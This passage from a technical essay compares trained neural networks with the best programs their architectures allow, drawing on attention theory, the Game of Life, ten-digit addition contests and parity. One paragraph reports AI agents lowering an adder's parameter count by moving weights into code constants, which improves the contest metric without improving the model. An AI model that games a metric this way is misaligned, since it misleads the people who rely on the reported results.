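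Changing how the answers y are generated has much less effect. Mahankali and colleagues generate y with a nonlinear function, such as a neural network of any depth with random weights, as long as the family of functions is unchanged by a rotation or a change of sign. The best program is still one step of gradient descent for linear regression, though possibly with a different step size.

### Whether training gets there

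Knowing the optimum doesn't show that training finds it, because the loss is not convex in the weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved in 2023 that gradient flow on the population loss reaches it under certain conditions. *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (Lu, Lu and Nowicki, 2024) describes these conditions as special starting weights and the exclusion of some weights from the analysis. The excluded weights are zero, which leaves a single number v, which scales the y's, and a d-by-d table U from the keys and queries. The sign symmetry above implies that gradient flow would keep the excluded weights at zero if they started there, but not that it would bring them to zero from other starting values.

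For inputs with equal variance in all directions and no noise, a short argument shows why the flow succeeds. The layer's estimate is now a = vUc, and the loss is

L = L_BO + n(n + d + 1)·‖vU − I/(n + d + 1)‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. Gradient flow keeps v² − ‖U‖² constant. If v starts out larger in size than U, this constant is some positive number k, and v² can never fall below k. The squared length of the gradient is then always at least 4kn(n + d + 1) times the remaining excess loss. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to that squared length, so the excess shrinks at least exponentially and the flow can't get stuck.

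The single ReLU with an output weight had a similar conserved quantity, which prevented a unit with the wrong sign from recovering. Here v also keeps its sign, but this makes no difference because U can change sign freely, and a negative v with a negative U computes the same function as two positive ones.

Training fails from some starting points. If v is zero and the diagonal of U sums to zero, as it does when U is zero, the layer always outputs zero and the gradient is zero, so the loss stays at 5. A small change to the weights can lower the loss from any of these points, and a random start would almost never land on one. Lu and colleagues identified all such points for the reduced system and described the flow around them. They also wrote out the equations for the full set of weights, but analysed those in detail only in a low-dimensional case.

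With d = 5 and n = 20, training from a suitable start ends with a loss of 1.15, a training gap of zero and an architecture gap of 1.15. Someone who compared this layer only with least squares, which has a loss of 0, might well blame the training for the difference.

### Running the layer more than once

When one step of gradient descent isn't enough, a *looped transformer* can take more by feeding a layer's output back into the same layer, using the same weights on each pass. If each pass takes one step of size η, the error in the estimate after K passes is (I − ηS)^K β.

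For d = 5 and n = 20, the fourth-power averages of S are still manageable by hand:

| Machine | Best step sizes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1/26 | 1.15 |
| Two passes, same weights | 1/27 both times | 0.50 |
| Two layers, separate weights | 1/16 and 1/39 | 0.36 |

The two lower rows assume that each pass uses one step size for all directions. The loop has no more weights than the single layer but takes twice the computation, so under bounded optimality it is a different machine with a different best program.

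In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved that, within a restricted family of weights, the best looped program is K steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioner is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. They also proved that gradient flow comes close to this program when the inputs have equal variance in all directions and an additional list of weights stays at zero. Their proof uses gradient dominance, which means that the gradient is too large for the flow to stop unless the loss is very small.

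The theorem about the optimum applies only to very long prompts. Its condition is 8Kd²/√n ≤ 1/2^(2K), which for two passes (K = 2) and d = 5 requires about 41 million examples in each prompt. At that length the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 1, while the exact formula for a single pass gives a loss of 0.0000007. The guarantee is therefore far too loose to show that a second pass helps.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, pointed out that this weakness holds for every n, d and number of loops. They improved the bound by showing that, once n is large enough compared with dK², gradient flow can bring the loss down to roughly (K²d·log²d / n)^K, ignoring constant factors. A single pass achieves about d²/n, so two or more passes now have a proven advantage on large problems. This corrected the estimate without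 changing the earlier description of the optimum. Experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues had already suggested that the problem was in the proof, not the training. With d = 5, the looped layer converged for every n above 1, including prompts with fewer examples than coefficients.

Huang and colleagues' main result concerns another way to reuse a layer, *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate results and then takes them as further input. Their layer must output the coefficients β themselves. With a single pass, its best program is again one step of gradient descent. If it can write down its estimate after each step, about log d steps are enough to recover β almost exactly. They proved that gradient flow finds such weights, but they changed the training as well as the machine, by showing the network the correct intermediate estimates during training. The proof also starts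 from specially arranged weights and holds one weight fixed. In an experiment with d = 10 and n = 20, they dropped the special start and used Adam, a refinement of stochastic gradient descent. The loss, which they define as half the squared error, still fell nearly to zero, compared with 1.77 for the best possible single pass.

Less has been proved about networks with several layers that have separate weights. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues found the form of the optimum, assuming the weight tables are symmetric and mostly zero. For deeper networks, they proved only that certain multi-step programs are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be the optimum or a saddle point that training would leave. In their three-layer experiments, the loss at these points was close to zero, so they suspect the points are optimal.

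### Putting the softmax back

Practical transformers use softmax, for which the two symmetries don make the optimum as easy to find. Recent proofs use the fact that softmax attention becomes linear when there are many tokens. If the tokens follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, weighting them by exponential scores shifts their average without changing the shape of the distribution. For a query x and a merged key-query matrix V, the average approaches ΣVᵀx, which is linear in x.

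Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, used this to prove convergence for softmax networks of any depth with all layers training at once. They believe it is the first such result. The loss above the Bayes level falls exponentially with training steps to a floor roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Unlike most of the proofs above, this one covers a finite training set and not just the population loss.

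The result depends on substantial conditions. The network learns one fixed linear map from noisy data, so this is not in-context learning. The correction that the attention layers add to their input must be symmetric and positive definite, meaning it stretches space along perpendicular axes and never flips it. Training uses a purpose-built algorithm, Hera-PSD, instead of plain gradient descent on the weights. Hera-PSD changes the coordinates of the weights according to the covariance of each layer's tokens and adds a penalty to the loss. The convergence results that Goel and colleagues list for in-context regression with softmax concern single layers.

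They also tried their methods on a task the theorem doesn't cover, predicting the next state of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. After 4,096 updates, a three-layer network trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, had a mean test error of 2.22. Muon, a newer optimiser, reached 1.83. Hera-PSD reached 0.27, and Hera, a simpler variant which has no convergence proof, reached 0.04. The attention layers were the same throughout, so AdamW left a training gap of at least about 2.2 on this task at that budget.

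### Where the derivation breaks down

The symmetries disappear when the data have more structure. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave the linear attention layer examples from *Markov chains*, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each token is a chain of zeros and ones. All chains in a prompt share the same transition probabilities, and the layer must predict the last state of the query chain. States of 0 and 1 don't average to zero, so flipping signs no longer cancels anything.

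Ding and colleagues first solve an easier problem. Multiplying out the layer's formula turns the prediction into a sum in which the weights appear only in certain combinations, such as u₁m₂ + u₂m₁. If each combination could take any value independently, the loss would be strictly convex and its single minimum could be found by solving linear equations. But there are far more combinations than weights (105 versus 36 for chains with five input states), so the ideal combinations may not correspond to any weights.

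This can happen even in the smallest case. Take chains of two states whose first state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a prompt with one example chain (x, y). When the query starts with 1, the layer predicts

(u₁x + u₂y)(m₁x + m₂y)

and when it starts with 0, the layer always predicts 0. Transition probabilities are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the example went from 1 to 0, the best guess at the probability that a 1 is followed by another 1 is 1/3, so u₁m₁ should be 1/3. If the example started at 0, it carries no information about this probability, so u₂m₂ should be 1/2. If it went from 1 to 1, the best guess is 2/3, which requires u₁m₂ + u₂m₁ to be 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. But the product of u₁m₂ and u₂m₁ has to be 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and two real numbers with that product can't add up to −1/6.

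Ding and colleagues give a formula for the best weights for chains of this length. The formula includes the square root of a number that is negative with a single example, so it gives no real weights in that case. With twenty examples the number is positive and suitable weights exist. For longer chains, they give a case in which no weights match.

The minimum of the easier problem is a lower bound on L_BO, so we can use it to bound a program's training gap without knowing the best program. In the two-state case with one example, the lower bound is 0.399. A numerical search over real weights finds a program with a loss of 0.411, so its training gap is at most 0.012. The Bayes loss is 0.236, so most of the program's excess over it is an architecture gap.

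Ding and colleagues also present a theorem that recovering the weights from the ideal combinations is NP-hard as the chains get longer. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether two planes can separate two sets of points so that one set occupies exactly three of the four regions. They then write this problem as equations of the same general kind as the layer's, with some variables held fixed.

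The theorem seems too strong as stated. The layer's equations require several quadratic polynomials to factor into pairs of linear ones, all sharing the factor from u. Each polynomial has at most two linear factors, apart from scale, so one can factor any of them, try each factor as u, and solve linear equations for everything else. This is fast even for long chains. The factoring is easy because the layer has equations that the geometric problem lacks. When no weights match the ideal combinations, finding the best compromise is harder and has no known formula, but the theorem doesn't address that task.

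A trained network's results are hard to interpret without knowing the best program its architecture can run. On chains with three possible states, Ding and colleagues' one-layer networks averaged 0.55 accuracy and their three-layer networks averaged 0.98. The limits of a single layer could plausibly explain the difference, but we can't tell from these two numbers alone how much of it was a training gap.

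### How hard the general problem is

For arbitrary data there is probably no such shortcut. Fitting even one or two ReLUs can be NP-hard, as the previous section described, and the general problem with real-valued weights may be harder still. The training problem here is to decide whether any weights bring the loss on a given data set down to a given level. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved in 2021 that this problem is complete for the *existential theory of the reals* for certain networks, and Bertschinger and colleagues extended the result to fully connected networks in 2023. The existential theory of the reals covers questions about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Completeness means that the training problem is one of these questions and that a computer can quickly translate any other such question into it.

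All NP problems translate into questions of this type, but the reverse is probably false. A proposed solution to an NP problem is short enough to write down and quick to check, whereas the best real-valued weights may have no such description. Even the pair of equations ab = 2 and a = b has only irrational solutions, and larger systems can require much more complicated numbers. If the machine stores its weights at finite precision, as bounded optimality assumes, one can write down a proposed setting and compute its loss on the data set. The problem is then in NP, though no known method solves every case quickly.

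None of these results depends on the exponential-time hypothesis, so the refutation mentioned in the previous section doesn't affect them. The derivations and convergence proofs for attention use no hardness assumption, and the completeness results only translate one problem into another.

Worst-case hardness means that every fast method must fail on some data set, unless fast methods exist for all of NP. It doesn't show that the data sets people have in practice are hard. The attention layer's loss is also non-convex in the weights, yet symmetric data make its minimum easy to find. Even when the answers in the prompt come from a deep random network, which makes them hard to predict, the best program for this small layer is still a single gradient step.

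However, the hardness proof for halfspaces showed that well-behaved inputs don't guarantee an easy search. Gradient descent can also fail to learn parity, which is whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones, even though the rule is simple and the bits are uniformly random.

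## Comparing trained networks with hand-built ones

When nobody can derive the best program, a good program built by hand can take its place in the comparison. In a hand-built network, a person or a compiler has set the weights. Its loss, L_built, can't be lower than L_BO, so for a trained network with the same architecture,

L_run − L_BO ≥ L_run − L_built

If the trained network does worse than the built one, its training gap is at least the difference in loss. If it does better, the builder missed a better program, and the comparison gives no useful bound. The method works best when the built network makes no mistakes, because L_BO is then zero and the training gap equals the trained network's loss.

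The next step is to train the identical architecture from many random starting points and count the runs that match the built program. After that, one can start training at the built weights themselves and at slightly altered copies of them. If training stays there and comes back after small changes, the built program is a stable minimum, and the failures from random starts are failures to reach it. If training moves away and the population loss falls, the built program wasn't the best one. If the training loss falls while the population loss rises, the problem lies in the objective or the sample, and a better optimiser could make things worse. (Both losses can also rise, for example when the steps are too large for a narrow minimum.)

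### Writing a program into weights

A person can work out the weights of a very small network on paper, and can use a compiler to produce the weights of a transformer. RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has operations that match the parts of a transformer. One operation selects which tokens each token attends to, another averages values over the selected tokens, and arithmetic on a single token corresponds to the feed-forward layers. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into weights. ALTA, a compiler from 2024, can also express loops by running the same layer repeatedly. To compute parity, a program could use attention to count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd.

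In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used ALTA to compile an interpreter for a general-purpose computer into a transformer's weights. The interpreter runs a program encoded in a learned prefix before the input. With enough layers and a long enough prefix, the transformer can run any program that finishes within a given limit on time and memory. So if a task has a short algorithm, a large enough transformer can usually carry it out, but whether training finds weights that do so is an open question.

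### The Game of Life

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020) used it as a test in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* because a tiny network can compute the rule exactly.

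Their network is *convolutional*, which means that it applies the same few weights to every 3-by-3 patch of the grid. Two ReLU units look at each patch, a third ReLU unit combines their outputs, and a last unit turns the result into a probability that the cell will be alive. Including biases, that makes 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 weights. Write N for the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. The weights that Springer and Kenyon set by hand compute

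h₁ = ReLU(N + 0.1c − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(N + c − 2)

z = ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁)

The cases near the boundary come out like this:

| Cell now | Live neighbours | h₁ | h₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| alive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

The last unit converts z into a probability within about two billionths of 0 or 1, so the logarithmic loss is also about two billionths. Since the loss can't be negative, L_BO must lie between 0 and that value. A stack of n copies of the network predicts n steps ahead with 23n + 2 weights.

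Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 copies of the one-step network from random weights, using Adam and a million random boards of 32 by 32 cells. They counted a run as a success only if the network got every cell right. Three of the 64 runs (4.7%) succeeded.

With so few successes, the true success rate could be from about 1% to 13%. If the threshold for the reachable set is one successful run in a hundred, the correct program probably still belongs to it, and restarts can remove the training gap of a typical failed run. At a success rate of 4.7%, 63 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success.

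For two to five steps, the smallest network never succeeded in 64 runs. This doesn't rule out a low success rate, because a procedure that succeeds in 1% of runs would still fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a success.

Wider networks succeeded more often. Tripling the minimum width raised the success rate above 50% for one step, and quadrupling it did the same for two steps. The number of weights grows faster than the width, because every unit in a wide layer connects to every unit in the next. The one-step network has 85 weights at triple width instead of 25, and the two-step network has 453 at quadruple width instead of 48. For three, four and five steps, no width up to 24 times the minimum raised the success rate above 50%. A three-step network at 24 times the minimum width has nearly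 25,000 weights, while the hand-built one has 71.

Oddly, the wide four-step networks did better than the three-step ones. Springer and Kenyon weren't sure why, but suggested that the difference might be noise, or that three, four and five steps might be about equally hard.

Widening the network also helped more than rerunning the narrow one would. Three runs of the narrow network, with 75 weights in total, would succeed at least once only 13% of the time. Springer and Kenyon connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that large networks train well because they probably contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. But a wider network is a different architecture, so its success doesn't close the narrow network's training gap.

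### How much depends on the set-up

Part of the failure rate comes from Springer and Kenyon's choices. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) trained nearly the same network with squared error as the loss, but left out the last unit, leaving 23 weights. They tried seven learning rates for each of ten optimisers. With Adam, 24 of 100 runs succeeded. Their boards may explain some of the improvement, because 38% of the cells were alive on average. Springer and Kenyon's own success rate rose to 14% when 35% of cells were alive.

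Bibin and Dereventsov also replaced the ReLU in the first layer with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, and 89 of 100 training runs succeeded. With their hand-built weights, the tanh network outputs 1.06 for some cells that should be 1 and 0.08 for some that should be 0, but every cell is correct after rounding. The ReLU network can represent the rule exactly but is much harder to train.

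Minimal networks learned even the two-step task, in 2% of runs with ReLU and 15% with tanh. Running the one-step network twice with the same weights raised these rates to 8% and 44%. When Bibin and Dereventsov trained on a single board they had designed to be full of informative patterns, the tanh network with separate weights for each step succeeded in 68% of runs. They never got a minimal network to learn three or more steps.

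Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, changed the activation function to a quadratic with learned coefficients, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x². All 128 runs learned the one-step rule with 34 trainable parameters. All 128 also succeeded with 29, when Ahmed and Davis froze the weights after the first layer and trained only the first layer and the coefficients. (Their paper gives 69 weights for the triple-width ReLU network, but counting every connection gives 85.)

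| Study | Activation | Trainable parameters | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | 25 | 3 of 64 |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | 23 | 24 of 100 |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | tanh, then ReLU | 23 | 89 of 100 |
| Ahmed and Davis | ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Ahmed and Davis | x² | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Ahmed and Davis | learned quadratic | 34 or 29 | 128 of 128 each |

The 16 failures with ReLU don't contradict the older result. At a success rate of 4.7%, 16 runs would all fail almost half the time.

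A quadratic suits this task because of the shape of the function the network needs. A cell will be alive exactly when N + c/2 lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and the nearest values for other cells are 2 and 4, so the function must be high in the middle and low on both sides. One ReLU unit can't produce that shape, so the ReLU network needs both of its first-layer units. A parabola already has it, so a single unit that squares N + c/2 − 3 would be enough. The networks that Ahmed and Davis trained had two such units, so in a sense they had a spare, as the widened ReLU networks did, which may explain part of their advantage.

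### Starting near a solution

Springer and Kenyon also tested what happens near a known solution, using trained weights rather than their hand-set ones. They took a one-step run that had succeeded, altered its starting weights and trained 128 copies for each kind of change. Flipping the sign of one randomly chosen weight made about 20% of the copies fail. With four to six flips, more than half failed. Adding a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 to every weight made 36% fail. Signs also mattered in the one-unit example, where a ReLU weight that started on the wrong side of zero could never cross it under gradient flow.

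When Springer and Kenyon flipped one sign in the finished weights and trained again, about 90% of the copies failed. A sign flip moves a weight by twice its size, and the finished weights had a standard deviation of about 2.2 (the paper prints it with a minus sign), so a typical flip changes a weight by about 3. That is a big change, although Springer and Kenyon call it small. They also report that small random changes to the finished weights had little effect, because the weights were large. The trained solution therefore looks like a stable minimum that is hard to reach from further away.

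Nye and Saxe (2018) studied the smallest networks for parity and for the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Those networks converged only when training started close to a solution.

Hand-set weights need more care in this test because small changes can break them. In the Game of Life network, a dead cell with three live neighbours puts the first unit exactly at its threshold, where N + 0.1c − 3 is zero. If the bias rises from −3 to −2.94, h₁ becomes 0.06 and z falls from 1 to 0.4, so the network wrongly predicts that the cell stays dead. Gradient descent can still repair this, because lowering the bias would reduce the loss. But if the bias rises to −2.89, z is zero for every cell with three live neighbours. The third ReLU then blocks the gradient, so the gradient from those mistakes reaches only the bias of the last unit.

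Rescaling can make the same program less sensitive to changes in its parameters. Multiplying the first unit's weights and bias by 10 and replacing the −10 with −1 leaves the function unchanged, but the bias can then rise by 0.5, instead of 0.05, before any prediction changes. The result of a test near one set of built weights may therefore depend on how the builder scaled them, so the test is worth repeating with several equivalent versions.

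### Adding ten-digit numbers

Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. It has collected dozens of hand-built and trained networks. The contest started when Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same prompt. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex trained one with 1,644. By mid-April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-built entry had 10. Both got every test sum right.

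*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a write-up by one builder, starts from the idea that attention is the obvious tool for accumulating over digits. One hand-coded entry with 36 parameters lowers each attention score by log 10 for every position further back. Attention converts scores to proportions with exponentials, so each digit gets a tenth of the weight of the digit after it. For 123 written units first, as 3 2 1, the result is proportional to 1 + 0.2 + 0.03 = 1.23, or 123 with the decimal point moved. This entry uses double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Single precision keeps only about seven, too few to represent every ten-digit number exactly. The entry seems to need fewer weights partly because its arithmetic is so precise.

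Trained entries have become smaller too. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that also gets every test sum right, though the April table lists only a 67-parameter version. Zarechnev started from another contestant's 242-parameter design and inspected trained weights for parameters that could be removed. In one network, the ten digits lay on an ellipse whose two radii differed by only 0.5%, so Zarechnev made it a circle, which removed one parameter. In the resulting 74-parameter network, one of the five dimensions used for matching positions had weights close to zero, and dropping it removed three more. The last step was to use a single table of ten numbers in three places.

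The same change could fail in one network and work in another, so none of this followed a plan. For example, sharing one list of scaling weights between all the normalisation steps left a six-dimensional network at 61.5% accuracy but worked in a five-dimensional one.

The training data mattered as well. The hardest sums have long carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1. An incoming carry changes the outgoing one only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. So the chance that a carry travels through k more places is about 10^−k, and random sums rarely contain long carries. Zarechnev first made 30% of the training examples carry-heavy and withdrew them once accuracy per digit passed 90%. Accuracy then dropped, the examples came back, and the cycle repeated. With 75 parameters, only about one random start in ten succeeded.

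Zarechnev then raised the share of carry-heavy examples to 80% and phased them out on a fixed schedule. All three random starts of the 74-parameter model succeeded. Its architecture differs from the earlier one by a single parameter, so most of the earlier failures probably came from the training rather than the architecture. Zarechnev reports only one successful random start for the 57-parameter version, so its success rate is unknown.

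Hand-built adders have also shrunk since April's ten-parameter one. *TinyAdder* has 9 parameters, but its author admits that it stretches the rules, because the code expands nine numbers into all the weights. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* a 5-parameter adder that passed all 10,010 of the contest's checks. An AI agent designed it in eight minutes for $1.05. Ganesan puts the previous record at 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 under a disputed count. If agents can build programs this cheaply, the first step of the comparison may soon be practical for many more tasks.

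### What the parameter counts leave out

Zarechnev treats the extra parameters in trained adders, relative to hand-built ones, as overhead from training. The write-up compares a trained adder's 57 parameters with about 40 for a hand-built one and gets an overhead ratio of 1.43. The same trained network would have a ratio of 5.7 against the ten-parameter entry and 11.4 against Ganesan's.

A more basic problem is that these networks have different architectures. The ten-parameter entry represents each token with two numbers, while the 62-parameter entry uses three, and they encode positions differently. The 62-parameter network got every test sum right, so it has almost no training gap in accuracy within its own architecture. To find a gap, someone would have to train the ten-parameter architecture itself from many random starts, and the leaderboard has no results from such runs.

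A network's size also depends on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts tied weights, which share a single value, only once, and leaves out fixed position codes. For example, MicroAdder stores its digits in three parameters, which a formula expands into a table of 20 numbers. Another ten numbers are fixed before training and don't count. The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest that counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, according to its *About the Addition Competition*. The same network could therefore have a higher parameter count in Paradigm's contest than on AdderBoard.

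In a later session, Ganesan's agents reduced the parameter count further, to one, by turning four of the five weights into constants in the code. The count went back to five under a stricter rule. If they had made the fifth weight a constant too, the architecture would have had only one program, which would have been bounded-optimal by definition. Moving weights from the program into the architecture lowers the parameter count, and it can also eliminate the training gap without any improvement in training.

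### Checking the objective

A hand-built program can also be used to check the training objective. If the hand-built program scores worse on that objective than the trained one, improving the search won't make training find the hand-built program.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir ran this check in 2024 on a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The task was a simple formal language for which they knew a perfect set of weights. Those weights were not an optimum of the usual loss, even with the common penalties on large weights. This can happen when a network lowers its loss slightly by fitting accidents of a finite sample, such as which string lengths happen to be common. When they used description length as the objective, the correct weights became an optimum.

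Description length adds up two costs, both in bits:

total = bits to describe the weights + bits to describe the right answers, given the network's predictions

The first term penalises complicated weights, and memorising a larger sample in them takes more bits. The second is the ordinary logarithmic loss, summed over the data. Shaw and colleagues designed a version of this objective for transformers that gradient descent can be applied to. In their version, describing the weights takes fewer bits when they cluster around a few values, as hand-built weights tend to.

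They tested it on parity, using ALTA to build a solution. The description length of that solution is an upper limit on the lowest possible description length, just as L_built is an upper limit on the lowest possible loss.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
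| Random | description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built with ALTA | description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The built program's total is less than 1/3,000 of the total for the randomly started network trained on the same objective. Because the built program scores much better on that objective, the failure here is due to the optimiser.

Under the ordinary loss, the size of the training gap depends on the data distribution. The randomly initialized network's loss is only 25 bits from perfect over the whole training set, so it seems to have hardly any gap on similar data. On strings of unfamiliar length, its accuracy is close to guessing, while the ALTA weights still get everything right.

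To find out why the optimiser fails, Shaw and colleagues tested an even simpler case, a two-layer network that only has to copy its input. Training from random weights again produced a network with a much longer description length than a hand-built solution. The hand-built weights form several tight clusters. During training, the clusters that the objective uses to describe the weights merged into one broad cluster, so every weight took many bits to describe. Shaw and colleagues suspect that this collapse is one cause of the failure, and suggest looking for optimisation methods that prevent it.

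## Checking whether the gradient carries enough information

Parity, where training missed the ALTA solution, is also the task where researchers best understand why gradient descent fails. A small network can compute parity, and a few dozen examples are enough to work out the rule, but the gradient is almost the same whichever bits the rule depends on.

### A small network that computes parity

Take the parity of a secret subset of n input bits, with the label 1 for odd and 0 for even. Write s for the number of ones in the subset. One layer of ReLU units can turn s into the label:

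z = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3) + …

The sum rises to 1 at s = 1, falls to 0 at s = 2, and keeps alternating. At s = 3, for example, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each unit computes s by giving the bits in the subset a weight of 1 and all other bits a weight of 0, and a subset of k bits takes k units. With 40 inputs and 40 units, the network has 1,680 weights and can compute every parity on 40 bits, so L_BO is zero for all of them.

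The examples also contain enough information. Let v_i be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Every example then gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Their only solution is v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0, v₃ = 1, so the label depends on bits 1 and 3. This method is Gaussian elimination. For 40 bits, 50 random examples determine the subset with a probability above 99.9%, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly. (The labels have to be correct. If some of them are wrong, elimination breaks down, and the problem may be hard for every algorithm.)

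Gradient descent does much worse. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units on randomly chosen parities. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as the number of bits grew. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time, though it had ten times as many units as the construction above needs.

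In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) tested a visual version of the parity problem. Each image was a 13-by-13 grid whose squares were black with probability 1/2, and the network had to say whether the number of black squares was odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The architecture can run the right program. If s is the number of black squares, two units in the first layer can compute |s − 85|, and 85 units in the next layer can compute the parity from that. A thousand examples are also far more than Gaussian elimination needs for 169 squares.

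### How much of the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain the failure with a short calculation. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let h(x) be the target, p(x) the network's output and g(x) the list of slopes of that output, one per weight. For a loss of half the squared error, the gradient over the whole distribution is

E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)]

The term E[p(x)g(x)] is the same for every target. Everything the gradient reveals about h is in E[h(x)g(x)], which we can call the signal.

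Suppose the target is one of N *orthonormal* functions, meaning that each has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different ones averages zero. Parities on uniformly random bits have this property, because the product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that appear in only one of them, which is +1 as often as −1.

Orthonormal functions behave like perpendicular arrows of length 1. If we project any other arrow onto all of them, the squares of the projections add up to at most the square of its own length. Applied to g_j, the slope for weight j, this gives

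Σ_h (E[h(x)g_j(x)])² ≤ E[g_j(x)²]

Adding up over all the weights and dividing by N gives the result:

average over targets of ‖E[h(x)g(x)]‖² ≤ G²/N

where G² is the average squared length of g(x).

An example with two bits, each +1 or −1, illustrates this limit. The bits have four parities: the constant 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Suppose the slope for some weight is 1 when both bits are +1, and 0 otherwise. Its average square is 1/4, and so is its correlation with each parity. The four squared correlations are therefore 1/16 each and add up to 1/4. A different slope function with the same average square could correlate more strongly with one parity only by correlating less with others.

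For all parities on 40 bits, N is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, so the typical signal is at most G/2²⁰, about one millionth of G. Estimating the gradient from b random examples adds sampling noise of roughly G/√b. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would therefore take about 2⁴⁰ examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

The limit is much milder if the subset is known to be small. These are the values for a subset of exactly k bits out of 40:

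| Bits in the subset | Possible subsets | Typical signal, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16% of G |
| 3 | 9,880 | 1% of G |
| 5 | 658,008 | 0.12% of G |
| 10 | 848 million | 0.0034% of G |
| 20 | 138 billion | 0.0003% of G |

The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights. Widening the network may increase G, but the signal remains the same tiny fraction of G. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a similar bound for common classification losses.

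To prove that a whole training run fails, the argument needs some limit on precision as well as a weak signal at one point. If rounding or noise hides the signal at every step, runs on different parities receive nearly the same gradients and end at nearly the same program, which can be right for only a few of the parities.

### Learning from averages

The gradient over a whole distribution is a list of averages. Michael Kearns studied learners that work only with averages, called *statistical-query* learners. Such a learner chooses a function of an input and its label, and receives the average of that function with a small error. Kearns proved in 1998 that every such learner needs exponentially many queries to learn some parities, unless the errors are exponentially small.

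Abbe and Sandon replaced the worst case with an average. Their measure, *cross-predictability*, is how well one randomly drawn target predicts another:

CP = E[ (E[F(x)F′(x)])² ]

The inner average is over inputs, and the outer average is over two independent draws, F and F′, from the possible targets. If the draws always give the same function, CP is 1. For N equally likely orthonormal targets, CP is 1/N, the chance of drawing the same target twice. Unlike the earlier bound, CP also covers targets that partly overlap.

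They then proved a limit on gradient descent that computes each gradient from m fresh examples and adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights at every step:

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ)·(1/m + CP)^(1/4)

J is the junk flow, which is computed from a run where coin flips replace the labels. It is the sum, over all steps, of the learning rate times the length of the average gradient. The proof compares this run with the real one. At every step the two gradients differ only by the signal, which the noise mostly hides. The two final networks are therefore hard to tell apart, so the real one is right only about half the time, like a network trained on coin flips.

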